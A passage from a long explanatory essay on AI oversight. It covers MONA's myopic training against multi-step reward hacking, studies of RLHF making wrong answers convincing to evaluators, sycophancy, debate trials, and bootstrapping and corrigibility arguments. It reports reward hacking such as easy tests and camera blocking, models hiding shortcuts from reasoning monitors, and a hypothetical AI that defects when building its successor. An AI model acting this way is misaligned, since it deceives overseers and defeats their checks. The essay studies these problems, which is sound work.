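| Varied | 1 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1 |
| Correct but very easy | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Ordinary training pushes the system towards easy tests because they make the second step easier. MONA gives it no reason to prefer them, even if the overseer doesn't notice that they are too easy. Here, the overseer gives both sets of tests the same score.

This is an example of multi-step reward hacking, in which an AI earns an undeserved reward through two or more steps, none of which would be enough alone. MONA is meant to prevent hacks of this kind. MONA's developers acknowledge that it closely resembles reinforcement learning from human feedback, which usually rewards a chatbot for one reply at a time. The difference is that MONA can also use rewards from the environment.

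### What the theorem says

An agent has a control incentive on something if controlling it would help the agent do better by its own objective. Farquhar and colleagues prove (Theorem 3.1) that when a MONA agent chooses an action, it has control incentives only on the immediate situation, the immediate reward and the approval for that action. An agent under ordinary reinforcement learning also has control incentives on later situations and rewards.

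To prove this, Farquhar and colleagues draw a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. An agent has a control incentive on something if a path of arrows runs from the agent's action, through that thing, to something the agent is trying to maximise. In ordinary training, paths run through every later situation to every later reward. In MONA, the later rewards aren't part of the objective for the present action, so no path through a later situation leads to something that action is meant to maximise.

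The theorem does not rule out manipulation of the overseer. A MONA agent still has an incentive to make a human rater think that an action will have good results, for example by describing it misleadingly. Christiano acknowledged the same weakness in approval-directed agents.

The theorem is also about incentives, so it doesn't guarantee how an agent will behave. An agent might stumble on the first step of a reward hack because that step earns immediate reward, then exploit the hack one step later. Earlier training may also have given a model something like a character that pursues reward hacks for reasons of its own. Farquhar and colleagues wanted to prove that shorter planning horizons rule out certain hacks, but found that even simple versions of this claim need strong assumptions. In one small decision problem they constructed, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 points and an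 agent that looks two steps ahead loses 91. They think an agent is much less likely to find a harmful hack by accident than by planning, which seems right for complicated hacks.

The MONA paper also proves two results about performance. If the overseer's forecasts are perfect, a MONA agent performs as well as any agent could. If the forecasts instead describe how well an expert would do by taking over after each step, the MONA agent earns at least as much reward as the expert on average. MONA can therefore in principle exceed human performance, while a perfect imitator of the expert would only equal it. Both proofs assume that training finds the best possible action every time.

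### Three test environments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three environments they designed to produce multi-step reward hacking. In each comparison, both methods received the same feedback and differed only in whether later rewards could influence earlier steps.

The first environment was a full version of the testing example, using Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash. One task was to write a program that decides whether a triangle has at least two equal sides. If every test uses a triangle with two equal sides, a program that always answers "yes" will pass them all. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write tests like these, which all had the same correct output. Its measured reward rose, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests not used in training. Under MONA, the model earned less measured reward but wrote much better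 programs. It also tried the easy tests during training, but didn't learn to rely on them.

This result held across ten training runs for each method. The setup was somewhat artificial. The model was already good at such problems, so the researchers had to tell it to act as a bad programmer to give training something to improve. They believe this affected what the model tried and learned.

A second environment simulated loan decisions. Ordinary training produced a model whose decisions depended on applicants' nationality, despite a monitor meant to prevent this. When a model was trained with MONA instead, its decisions didn't depend on nationality.

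The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid on which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. A camera ends the task when it detects a box going in. The agent earns 1 point for each box and loses 0.01 for each step. The designers want it to deliver one box, but it can also block the camera with a box and then deliver two. The point for the second box offsets the penalty for 100 extra steps, so an agent that plans far enough ahead will block the camera. The MONA agent delivered one box and did not block the camera. In another run, the agent had already learned to block the camera, and training with MONA made it stop.

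In Camera Dropbox, they also varied the quality of the overseer's forecasts, starting with perfect forecasts and adding more and more random error. As the error grew, the fully short-sighted agent delivered the box less reliably. Letting it plan a few steps ahead restored its performance, and even with a lot of error they could find a planning horizon long enough for the task but too short for the hack. In practice, designers would have to find such a horizon without knowing what the hack was.

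All three environments are small, and two of them involve only two steps. In a fourth, two agents bid against each other in auctions. Ordinary training didn't produce the collusion that the environment's designers expected, so it couldn't be used to test whether MONA would prevent collusion.

### When the overseer looks at the results

An overseer might try to make approval more accurate by looking at what happens after each step, but this can bring back reward hacking. Farquhar and colleagues tested a version of this in one of their language-model environments. After each first step, a fixed copy of a model finished the task, and its result served as the approval. Although the training was still short-sighted, the agent learned first steps that led the other model to complete the hack.

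The approval should therefore depend on whether a plan *seems* good to the overseer and not on how it turns out. This sounds perverse, since results are usually the best evidence about a plan. But if a system can produce results that only look good, rewarding those results will teach it to do so. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways of producing approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe:

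| Basis for the approval | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves | Rewards only plans that the overseer could carry out |
| The overseer predicts how useful the step will be if the agent continues | The overseer may misjudge the step |
| A stronger predictor, such as a prediction market, makes the forecast | The predictor may foresee a high reward without revealing that it comes from a hack |
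| The overseer finishes the task, perhaps in a simulator | The agent may steer the overseer into completing a hack unknowingly |
| The AI finishes the task in a simulator | Rewards any hack that works in the simulator |
| The AI finishes the task in the real world | Has the same incentives as ordinary reinforcement learning |

They expect the second way to be right in many cases, because people can often evaluate a plan they couldn't have come up with or carried out. The prediction market shows that a sensible improvement can easily defeat the purpose. Traders make money by predicting the reward correctly, whether or not the overseer would object to how the agent got it. More accurate forecasts are safer only if the forecaster shares the overseer's idea of what would be good.

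### Hacks that take one step

MONA does not prevent reward hacks that take a single step. In the testing environment, the model could write a program that recognised each test and returned the stored answer without solving the problem. Sycophancy is another single-step hack, since one flattering reply can earn a high rating. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend combining MONA with other methods that help overseers evaluate individual steps. They argue that single-step hacks are usually easier to detect than multi-step ones, because the overseer can see the whole hack at once.

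How much this helps depends on the size of a step. A step might be one reply in a conversation, one request to a website, or a thousand lines of code. Designers have to keep each step small enough that the overseer can evaluate it accurately and the agent can't do unacceptable damage with it. A very capable system might need only a very small step to do damage. Farquhar and colleagues say that the limit on step size could then be severe, and that nobody knows what it would be.

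### The price of understandable plans

MONA's other drawback is that it prevents the system from learning good strategies that the overseer can't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues say that AlphaGo's Move 37 would have been difficult, if not impossible, to learn under MONA. A developer who looks only at measured reward will think MONA inferior, because it will almost always earn less than well-optimised ordinary training. That judgement would have been wrong in the testing environment but right in Go, where the rules define winning exactly.

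So the method makes most sense where measured results are unreliable and a hidden failure would be serious. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers not to use MONA on the systems of the time, because developers could still catch most reward hacking and correct the reward, and the systems weren't powerful enough for the occasional failure to be catastrophic. They made an exception for any safety property so important that even a low rate of disguised failures would be unacceptable. They warn that ordinary training against an imperfect monitor resembles treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, because the failures that survive are the ones the monitor can't detect.

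### A learned overseer

In Camera Dropbox, the overseer's forecasts came from a calculation of the correct strategy, which no real overseer would have. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced them with the forecasts of a learned overseer, made of two simple models trained on examples of the agent's behaviour. One predicted the probability that an action belonged to the intended behaviour, and the other the probability that it belonged to a reward hack. The approval was the difference between the two. This tests Byrnes's first problem on a very small scale, since a learned stand-in does the judging.

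The table compares Heath's best run with a learned overseer to the results that MONA's developers had released:

| Training | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with a perfect overseer | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned overseer | 0% | 11.9% |

With the learned overseer, the agent never blocked the camera to score twice, but it seldom delivered the single box either. Heath warns that the agent may not have hacked only because it had too little training, since an agent that fails at almost everything can't carry out a hack. The run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and Heath ran most settings only once. The learned overseer's approval may also have been too noisy to teach the agent anything. With several hundred times more training, the same agent might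 have learned to deliver the box properly, or it might have found actions that the learned overseer wrongly approved.

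## How well human approval tracks quality

A system in training can exploit a human evaluator's mistakes as well as a learned overseer's. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets half of them right. An evaluator approves 90 per cent of the correct answers and 20 per cent of the incorrect ones. Further training then makes the incorrect answers more persuasive, and she approves 60 per cent of them:

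| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers she approves | 450 of 500 | 450 of 500 |
| Incorrect answers she approves | 100 of 500 | 300 of 500 |
| Approval rate | 55% | 75% |
| Share of approved answers that are correct | 82% | 60% |

The evaluator is as careful as before and would still judge the old model's answers well. But a developer who looked only at her approval rate would see it rise by 20 points and might think the model had improved.

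If the same training had also raised the share of correct answers to 80 per cent, then 86 per cent of the answers the evaluator approved would be correct, even though she was easier to fool. The reliability of approval therefore depends on both the evaluator and the system, and experimenters can measure it only on questions whose answers they already know.

### Training that made wrong answers convincing

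In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this change with human evaluators. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or college students, were given the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten students experienced in Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on tests they wrote.

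The models were trained using automatic stand-ins for human judgement. For the questions, one reward model was trained on people's general preferences between chatbot replies, and another on people's verdicts on similar arguments. For programming, models were rewarded for passing the two simplest available tests, because a pilot study had shown that evaluators relied on a few simple tests of their own.

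| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved, before and after | Evaluators' error rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Questions, specific reward | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. With the specific reward, the evaluators did worse than a coin toss.

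The programmers tried at least as hard with the trained model's programs as with the earlier model's, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests. But the new programs were harder to read, so the programmers had to rely on those tests, and the wrong programs often passed them. One wrong program passed every test the programmers wrote but only 27 per cent of the full set. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58 per cent of the full set, but its mistake was easy to find. When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead, the models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people much less often.

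In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the experiment's code and found serious problems. During training, the model saw so little of each passage that it couldn't have worked out the answer to about 87 per cent of the questions. The reward model saw none of the passage. Training could therefore reward arguments only for sounding good, not for being correct. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original setup, the model learned to choose the same letter, A or B, about 98 per cent of the time.

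They then used a newer model, gave it the full passages and let it reason step by step. Its accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training. They repeated only the version with the general reward and used no human evaluators. In the programming task, about a third of the problem descriptions were also cut short, a milder form of the same fault.

This critique greatly weakens the evidence that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people when the models could find the right answer. The evaluators still approved more wrong answers, however. The faulty setup also resembles what could happen without any bug when a task is too hard for both the system and its overseer. If neither can tell whether closing a village clinic will save lives, training on approval can still teach the system to argue persuasively.

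### Answers that please

Chandna and colleagues accept that commercial systems optimised for approval have misled people, but attribute this to feedback from users rather than from hired annotators. An annotator's job is to find mistakes, while someone who asks a chatbot about their own business plan may enjoy hearing that it is excellent. Sycophancy is therefore likely to be a bigger problem when the person rating an answer is the one it flatters.

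*Machine Bullshit* (2025) compares a model before and after training on human feedback. After training, more than 80 per cent of its answers received the top rating of 5, a 48 per cent increase. In a marketplace test, the model also used more of all four kinds of misleading language measured: empty rhetoric, vague "weasel words", unverified claims and paltering. Paltering means misleading someone with true statements, so an evaluator who checks each sentence for accuracy will miss it. For example, a seller might praise a used car's new tyres to avoid mentioning its brakes.

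A system can also defer to someone who is wrong about how to do a task. EconoTimes' *Misleading Advice Drives 46.7% Relative Decline in Gemini 3.1 Pro Test Score* (2026) reports a Google DeepMind experiment in which researchers added plausible but wrong suggestions to command-line tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro's pass rate fell from 67.4 to 36.0 per cent. Warning the model to watch for bad suggestions recovered only part of the loss.

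The experiment doesn't show whether approval training caused this deference, and a model that was merely obedient might behave the same way. The deference is bad for oversight in either case, because if a system adopts an evaluator's mistaken idea and she approves the result, her approval shows only that the system agrees with her.

Developers' own reports may not show how quickly models are becoming less sycophantic. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi complains that Google varied which earlier model it compared its new one with, so that the new one always came out ahead, and gives sycophancy as the clearest case.

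### What expertise adds

More skilled evaluators would probably make fewer mistakes. But the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' programming experiment were already skilled, and nine of the ten made more errors after the model was trained, even though programming offers the quick, clear feedback that builds expert intuition. The study had no comparison group of professionals, who might have done better.

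An expert's advantage may also come from knowing things the system doesn't. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people who could talk to a language model did better on hard questions than either people or the model alone. The original researchers had suggested that people succeeded partly by cross-examining the model. But on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with it were less likely to answer correctly. They may have asked more when a question was harder, so this doesn't show that cross-examination hurt them, but it is consistent with people using a simpler strategy of giving their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepting the model's.

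Suppose an expert knows the answers to 30 per cent of the questions, and a model gets 70 per cent right whether or not the expert knows them. With the simple strategy, the expert and the model together get 79 per cent right, because 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.79. That is 9 percentage points better than the model alone, although the expert hasn't detected a flaw in any of its arguments. If a better model gets 95 per cent right, the expert adds only 1.5 points.

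Recchia and colleagues also cite a review of 106 experiments on people working with AI. The combination usually outperformed either alone when the people were better at the task than the AI, but it usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Experts can therefore help most on tasks they still do better than the AI, whereas plans for overseeing very capable systems need them to help on tasks the AI does better.

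An expert's approval is also poor evidence of quality if it only means that the expert ran out of time. In an experiment described in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people had ten minutes to check each court case against a list of requirements. If they didn't finish checking a requirement, the software marked it as satisfied. By contrast, Wen and colleagues counted an evaluator who was exactly 50 per cent confident as rejecting the answer.

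### Whether help restores reliability

The simplest way to help evaluators is to let them question the system or look things up. Recchia and colleagues tested this with GPT-4, telling participants that the model was right most of the time but not always. In their first study, 192 people judged difficult questions on which GPT-4 was right 75 per cent of the time. Everyone could talk to the model, and half first read its arguments for *both* possible answers. These arguments made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but gave no overall advantage.

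Help can make people better at detecting errors without raising their total score, because most of the model's answers were right. If reading both arguments raised people's accuracy by 9 points on the wrong answers and lowered it by 3 points on the right ones, the effects would cancel out. An overseer who cares mainly about catching dangerous errors might still accept that tradeoff.

In the second study, people researched the model's long answers online, and half also had guidance from the model on how to check its claims. The guidance did not help overall. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues relate results like this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what a person already believes.

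Debate is a more ambitious form of help, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) gives the example of choosing a holiday, with one system recommending Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't need to know either fact beforehand. Debate is meant to stop a system from winning with a falsehood, because its opponent gains by exposing it. But while debate might help good judges, it might make judges who readily accept flattering or prejudiced arguments worse, because they will reward debaters for making those arguments.

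*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the largest tests with human judges. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about little-known technical subjects, in three rounds of at most 100 words a side. By design, about half of the 507 participants began with a mistaken belief about the general subject. For comparison, some participants questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one answer, and that answer was wrong half the time.

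| Human judges | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate and a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate and a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The gain from debate is statistically significant (p = 0.028), but individual judges still scored only about 8 points above guessing. The percentages imply that about 90 people judged debates and about 80 questioned an adviser. The 9-point gap between their final scores could easily be due to chance with groups of that size. Votes were more accurate than individual judges, although Carro and colleagues calculated them from judgements they had already collected. Group discussion after a debate did not improve accuracy.

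A tougher comparison is with someone who simply accepts a good model's answer. Several AI models in the same experiments, all weaker than the debaters, answered about 85 per cent or more of the questions correctly before seeing any debate. Copying their answers would have beaten the best human voting scheme by some 20 percentage points. Copying would not help against a system that deliberately gave wrong answers, which debate is meant to handle. But for ordinary errors, debate would have to improve a great deal to do better than copying.

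Debate helped AI judges less consistently. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent but cut the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. Discussion among AI judges sometimes favoured the wrong answer. In panels of seven copies of one model, judges in the minority abandoned a correct answer 16.5 per cent of the time and a wrong one 8.6 per cent. In panels of different models, they abandoned a correct answer 11.1 per cent of the time and a wrong one 27.8 per cent, so developers who replace human evaluators with an AI panel have good reason to use different models.

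Another option is to discard approvals that the judges are unsure of. Among Carro and colleagues' human judges, 61 per cent of all verdicts after debate were correct, compared with 75 per cent of those given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. This filter kept only 28 per cent of the verdicts. It might also fail under training, because Wen and colleagues' evaluators became surer of wrong arguments as well as more likely to accept them. A system could therefore learn to make mistakes that judges approve with high confidence.

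None of these human trials reproduces that pressure, since Carro and colleagues didn't train the debaters to win over their judges. Carro and colleagues also describe two other recent experiments that did use training. In one, training with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In the other, debate led to less reward hacking than ordinary training on AI feedback.

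Tools that read a model's internal activity could in theory work regardless of how persuasive the model is. Wen and colleagues tried one that had previously detected deliberately planted bad behaviour almost perfectly. It did little better than guessing when used to detect wrong programs written by the model they had trained.

### Approving the reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. An evaluator who reads this reasoning might see that a plausible answer relies on a fabricated quotation, or that a program passes its tests by a trick. Developers may also be tempted to reward good reasoning or penalise bad reasoning in training.

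Training that penalises a system for describing a shortcut is risky because the system can avoid the penalty by leaving the shortcut out of its reasoning instead of giving it up. To study how such training affects reward hacking, Google analysed an existing run that had put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent (*Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026).

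Signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves became 26 per cent more common. If shortcuts increased by the same proportion, those not mentioned in the model's reasoning rose from about 11 in 100 to about 46 in 126. Someone who monitored the model by searching its reasoning for mentions of shortcuts would have concluded that the problem was going away.

In a comparable run without this pressure, talk of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the pressure caused the silence. However, the run with the pressure was small and wasn't used for any released model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

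Google's policy is to avoid training directly against the monitors that read its models' reasoning. GDM Alignment's *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026) gives two reasons why that reasoning can be informative. On a hard enough task, a model has to write down information it needs, and because it learned from human text, it tends to write in language people can follow. The first reason alone would not be enough, since a model could write the information in a form nobody understands. Google's safety team has also studied when developers can safely train on reasoning without making it less readable.

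A model's reasoning can mislead readers even when the reasoning itself hasn't been trained. The Brazilian magazine Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a British government test in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of another OpenAI model's behaviour. Astra missed 19 per cent of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51 per cent when it also saw the full reasoning. The institute that ran the test warned that models from the same family may share blind spots. OpenAI didn't publish the number of records or explain why Astra missed more violations when it saw the reasoning. Other researchers have found cases where reading the reasoning helped a monitor catch problems that the actions alone didn't reveal.

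Exame also describes experiments at Anthropic in which researchers put hints in test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. When the researchers rewarded models for following hints to wrong answers, the models often made up other justifications. Mentioning the hint may be too strict a test of faithfulness, since a hint can shape the written steps without appearing in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed this test counted as faithful by other measures.

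Approving a system's plan is safer in one respect than approving its reasoning. If the system has to carry out the plan it submitted, its overseer can compare the plan with what the system does and reject any step that wasn't in it. Reasoning doesn't commit the system to anything, so an overseer who approves it may never find out what the reasoning left out.

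## Why approved gains in capability might preserve alignment

Approving a successor, meaning a more capable version of a system, is much harder than approving a plan, because the successor's most important decisions may come years later and may be too complicated for the overseer to follow. The main reason for thinking that alignment could survive a long series of such approvals is an argument by induction. This works like a row of dominoes, in which the first one falls and each one knocks over the next:

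1. The first system is aligned.
2. An aligned system and its overseer can together judge whether a slightly stronger successor is aligned.
3. They approve only aligned successors.
4. So every later system is aligned.

If the premises are true, the conclusion follows no matter how long the series is, and nobody has to judge a far more capable system alone. In an exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano said that before people try to build an aligned AI with an IQ of 200, they can build one with an IQ of 199. He expected the gap between successive systems to stay small because the usual training methods improve a system gradually.

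### Bootstrapping

In 2014, Christiano described bootstrapping, a way to keep overseers ahead of the systems they oversee. Suppose Hugh has to rate the actions of an assistant that is slightly smarter than he is. He can think about each action for longer than the assistant did, and he can ask the assistant for help. As the assistant learns from his ratings, the two become better at judging actions together, so they can oversee another slightly smarter assistant.

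*Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, a critique of a later version, summarises the procedure as

Aₙ₊₁ = Distil(Amplify(H, Aₙ))

where H is the human and Aₙ is the assistant after n rounds. Amplifying means combining the human with many copies of the assistant, much as in a small HCH tree. Distilling means training a single, faster system to do what the whole team does.

The new assistant should be better than the old one but worse than the team. Suppose the old assistant has an ability of 10 and the team 12. If the new assistant reaches 11, the team can still find the flaws in its plans. In the next round, the team might reach 13 and the assistant 12. Zhu explains in *Paul's research agenda FAQ* that thorough checks take a lot of resources, so the team makes them rarely and at random, and punishes any subversion very severely.

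If checks are rare, the punishment must be severe. If the team checks one action in 100, and an undetected act of subversion is worth 10 to the assistant, the penalty has to exceed 990 to make honesty the better choice. This assumes that a check always recognises subversion and that the team can still impose the penalty afterwards, so the threat of punishment gives no protection against an assistant that could take control with a single act.

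### The first system

Christiano would start with a system too limited to be dangerous. Zhu imagines one that has learned everything on Wikipedia and can answer new questions about people and the physical world, but has little time to reflect on each answer. Its overseers could train it to be cautious and helpful while it was still too weak to do harm they couldn't recognise.

A weak system's mistakes do little damage, but its weakness also makes its alignment hard to verify, because a system that can't seize power won't do so whatever its goals are. One researcher guessed that Yudkowsky would make a stronger objection, that any learning method able to produce even a simple aligned AI would also be powerful enough to produce dangerous hidden goals. Christiano answered that the first step needs only an AI similar to those that existed at the time, and he challenged critics to specify what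 such systems couldn't do. Models can now choose some machine-learning experiments as well as experts can. This supports Christiano's view that early systems would be useful assistants, but it isn't evidence of how those models would behave with more power.

### Judging a successor

A team whose members are all aligned may not be aligned as a whole. In one of Zhu's examples, some agents want to increase YouTube's revenue and suggest getting more views. Other agents, who don't know why the views matter, meet this goal by counting each view three times. Yudkowsky described a more extreme case, in which good people operate a computer by hand, each following rules for changing symbols. The program might do something terrible, and their goodness wouldn't prevent it because none of them would understand what the program was doing.

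Christiano agreed that aligned people could run a harmful program in this way. But he argued that misalignment comes from specific pressures, such as a search for whatever earns a high score. A team of safe members could therefore stay aligned if they were combined in ways that added ability without adding such a search. This premise is narrower than the original and easier to believe, but nobody has shown that enough safe ways of combining agents exist to reach high levels of ability. Zhu lists this as an open problem.

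Christiano's favourite precedent was AlphaGo Zero, which became superhuman at Go by repeatedly learning to imitate a slower, stronger version of itself. Yudkowsky pointed out that the rules of Go determined the winner in every round. Bootstrapping has no such outside check, so if the team's idea of good behaviour gradually changes, the team will judge the next system by the changed idea. Christiano replied that people who think for long enough will reach good enough answers to the questions they face. His argument then depends on whether a team of short-lived helpers is a fair substitute for a person with a long time to think.

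The size of each step also matters. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) analysed chains in which a trusted model oversees a stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. It measured general ability in Elo points, the chess rating scale, on which a player with a 400-point advantage scores about 91 per cent on average. For a gap of that size, the estimated chance of successful oversight was 51.7 per cent in a debating game, 13.5 per cent in Mafia (a game of hidden identities), and about 10 per cent in Backdoor Code and Wargames. The chances fell further for stronger systems. These results suggest that a chain of trusted models can fail even when its last member isn't vastly more capable than its first. However, the figures don't predict how real oversight would go, because success depends heavily on the rules of each game.

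### Approving only aligned successors

Even an excellent judge will make mistakes over a long series of approvals. If each approval has a 99 per cent chance of being correct, independently of the others, the chance that 100 in a row are all correct is only 37 per cent. Raising that chance to 90 per cent would require an error rate of about one in 1,000. The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiments made mistakes far more often, on much easier questions.

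A deceptive system would also have a good reason to wait. In a discussion of *How might we safely pass the buck to AI*, one participant imagined an AI that does six-month tasks safely but plans to defect when it gets the job of creating its successor. An overseer who relied only on the AI's past behaviour would see nothing wrong. The participant thought researchers might be able to detect such a plan, and that this would be easier than coping with a huge change in the kind of work the AI does.

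Zhu also raises a problem that doesn't require deception. An assistant might think only in ways that its overseer approves of and still lead him, one reasonable-looking step at a time, to almost any conclusion. Zhu considers this potentially severe, but says that a very capable human assistant could have the same effect and that more rational people are harder to mislead. The comparison with a human assistant is reassuring in the early rounds, but less so after many rounds, when the AI may be far more persuasive than any person.

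### The basin of attraction

The 37 per cent figure is calculated as if every mistake were permanent. Christiano answers that a system with the right disposition will help its overseers correct mistakes, so the induction doesn't need perfect alignment at every step. Zhu accepts that if one assistant delegates to another, and so on for 100 layers, the last one would by default have a very distorted idea of what the overseer wants. Each step therefore has to preserve something closer to alignment combined with the system's extreme caution about whether it really is aligned, which Christiano calls corrigibility.

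Christiano's *Corrigibility* (2017) defines a corrigible system broadly, as one that helps people find out whether they built the right AI, fix their mistakes, stay informed and remain in control. Christiano argued that such systems tend to become more corrigible over time, and so have a "broad basin of attraction", like a valley where a ball rolls towards the bottom from anywhere on the slopes.

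Suppose an assistant wrongly believes that Hugh cares more about punctuality than about honesty. If it pursues the values it has, it will build a successor with the same mistaken priorities. A corrigible assistant wants its successor to share *Hugh's* preferences, whatever they are. It may be wrong about them, but it knows he would want any error corrected, so it will try to give the successor a better understanding than its own. Christiano compared the usual picture of alignment to walking along a balance beam, and his own to walking along the bottom of a ravine, where the slopes guide a walker back after a small misstep.

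This applies only if the system is corrigible because its overseer wants it to be. An AI might instead have its own long-term goals and accept correction as a way to achieve them. Christiano thinks that even a slight difference between those goals and the overseer's would then make the AI and its overseer adversaries.

Christiano called the essay's argument "not at all formal" and granted that some small changes to a mind would throw it out of the ravine. A system that learned to be corrigible from examples could also fail in situations unlike those examples. Yudkowsky worried that a system might seem corrigible while it was less intelligent than people, then apply the same principle in some extreme way once it was more intelligent. Christiano expected corrigibility to shape how the system reasons, rather than be a rule that it would reconsider.

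Christiano also offered money for good objections to his approach. According to *Prize for probable problems*, Wei Dai received $5,000, mainly for points about how hard it is to learn corrigibility in small pieces. A helper that sees only a fragment of a task may be unable to tell whether the finished work will mislead anyone. Zhu reports that Christiano would be much more pessimistic about his whole programme if corrigibility could not be learned safely, or did not correct itself as he expects.

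### A simple model of inherited errors

A toy model with invented numbers, which is not taken from Christiano or his critics, shows what they disagree about. Let eₙ be the system's error after n rounds, meaning the distance between what it aims at and what its overseer wants. Each round passes on a multiple k of the old error and adds a small new one:

eₙ₊₁ = k·eₙ + 0.02

With a starting error of 0.3, the results are:

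| Round | k = 0.5 | k = 0.9 | k = 1 | k = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.50 | 1.10 |
| 20 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.70 | 3.16 |

When k is 0.5, each round removes half the inherited error, and the total settles at 0.04. When k is 1, each system passes on its errors unchanged, and they add up. When k is 1.1, inherited errors grow by 10% each round, perhaps because a misguided system gives its overseer bad advice about the next system.

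Whenever k is below 1, the error settles at 0.02 / (1 − k), whatever its starting size. The valley in this model therefore has no edge, which is unrealistic. A real system that was mistaken enough might start to resist correction, so k could be 0.5 for small errors and 1.1 for large ones. A single bad round could then push the error from the small range into the large one. Christiano believes that corrigibility keeps k below 1 for a wide range of starting errors, while his critics doubt that anything can keep it there across such a range.

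### Flaws that testing misses

*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (Gillen, 2025) argues that the basin is an abstract description of ordinary engineering, in which people test a design, find a problem, understand it and fix it. A corrigible AI doesn't interfere with this work, but that alone doesn't let engineers find every flaw.

Gillen compares them to shipbuilders who can test a new kind of cargo ship only on a lake. They can easily find and fix leaks, but the lake has no storms like the one the ship must survive in mid-ocean after ten years of wear. To prepare for that storm, the builders need a theory of how strong the waves will be and how much the bolts will rust. Without that theory, they will run out of visible faults to fix long before the ship is safe.

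An AI's flaws might not show until it has run ten large research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about what it wants. Gillen uses human examples to explain how they could stay hidden that long. Someone may have a desire they have never noticed because they never had a chance to satisfy it. Someone else may behave well out of habit until they examine the habit and reject it. Developers also tend to remove bad behaviour by training against examples of it, which might remove the cause or might only teach the system to pass the test.

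The toy model can represent this if we split the error into a visible part and a hidden part. Suppose the visible part starts at 0.25 with k = 0.5, the hidden part starts at 0.05 with k = 1.1, and each gains 0.01 per round. The total falls from 0.30 to 0.15 in three rounds, which gives the developers good reason to feel encouraged. But it is back above 0.30 by round 10 and reaches 0.93 by round 20, although the visible part has stayed at about 0.02 since round 10.

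Defenders of gradual improvement say that every problem fixed makes success more likely. Gillen agrees, but thinks the benefit levels off quickly once the obvious problems are gone. Another suggestion is to keep testing the AI and reading its written reasoning as it moves into new circumstances. Gillen replies that an AI capable of doing research could recognise a test, and that developers who trained away worrying thoughts might only hide the evidence. The Gemini training run that Google analysed supports the second point, because pressure on the model's written reasoning led it to leave more of its shortcuts unmentioned.

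One commenter asked why an AI couldn't notice a change in itself as it began and warn its developers. Gillen thought most such changes would be sudden, as when a person realises they don't endorse a habit. The commenter answered that people often take a long time to give up such habits, and that religious believers often lose their faith in stages. Gillen conceded that some changes might be slow enough for an AI to report. This concession seems important because the dispute is then about how many dangerous changes are gradual.

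Gillen concludes that the gradual approach is almost certain to fail, based on an informal exercise of imagining flaws that would pass every available test. Gillen admits that people who look for flaws may overestimate the risk. The exercise is a good reason not to assume that k is below 1 for errors nobody can see, but it can't show that failure is almost certain for machines whose workings nobody yet knows.

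### The overseer's own errors

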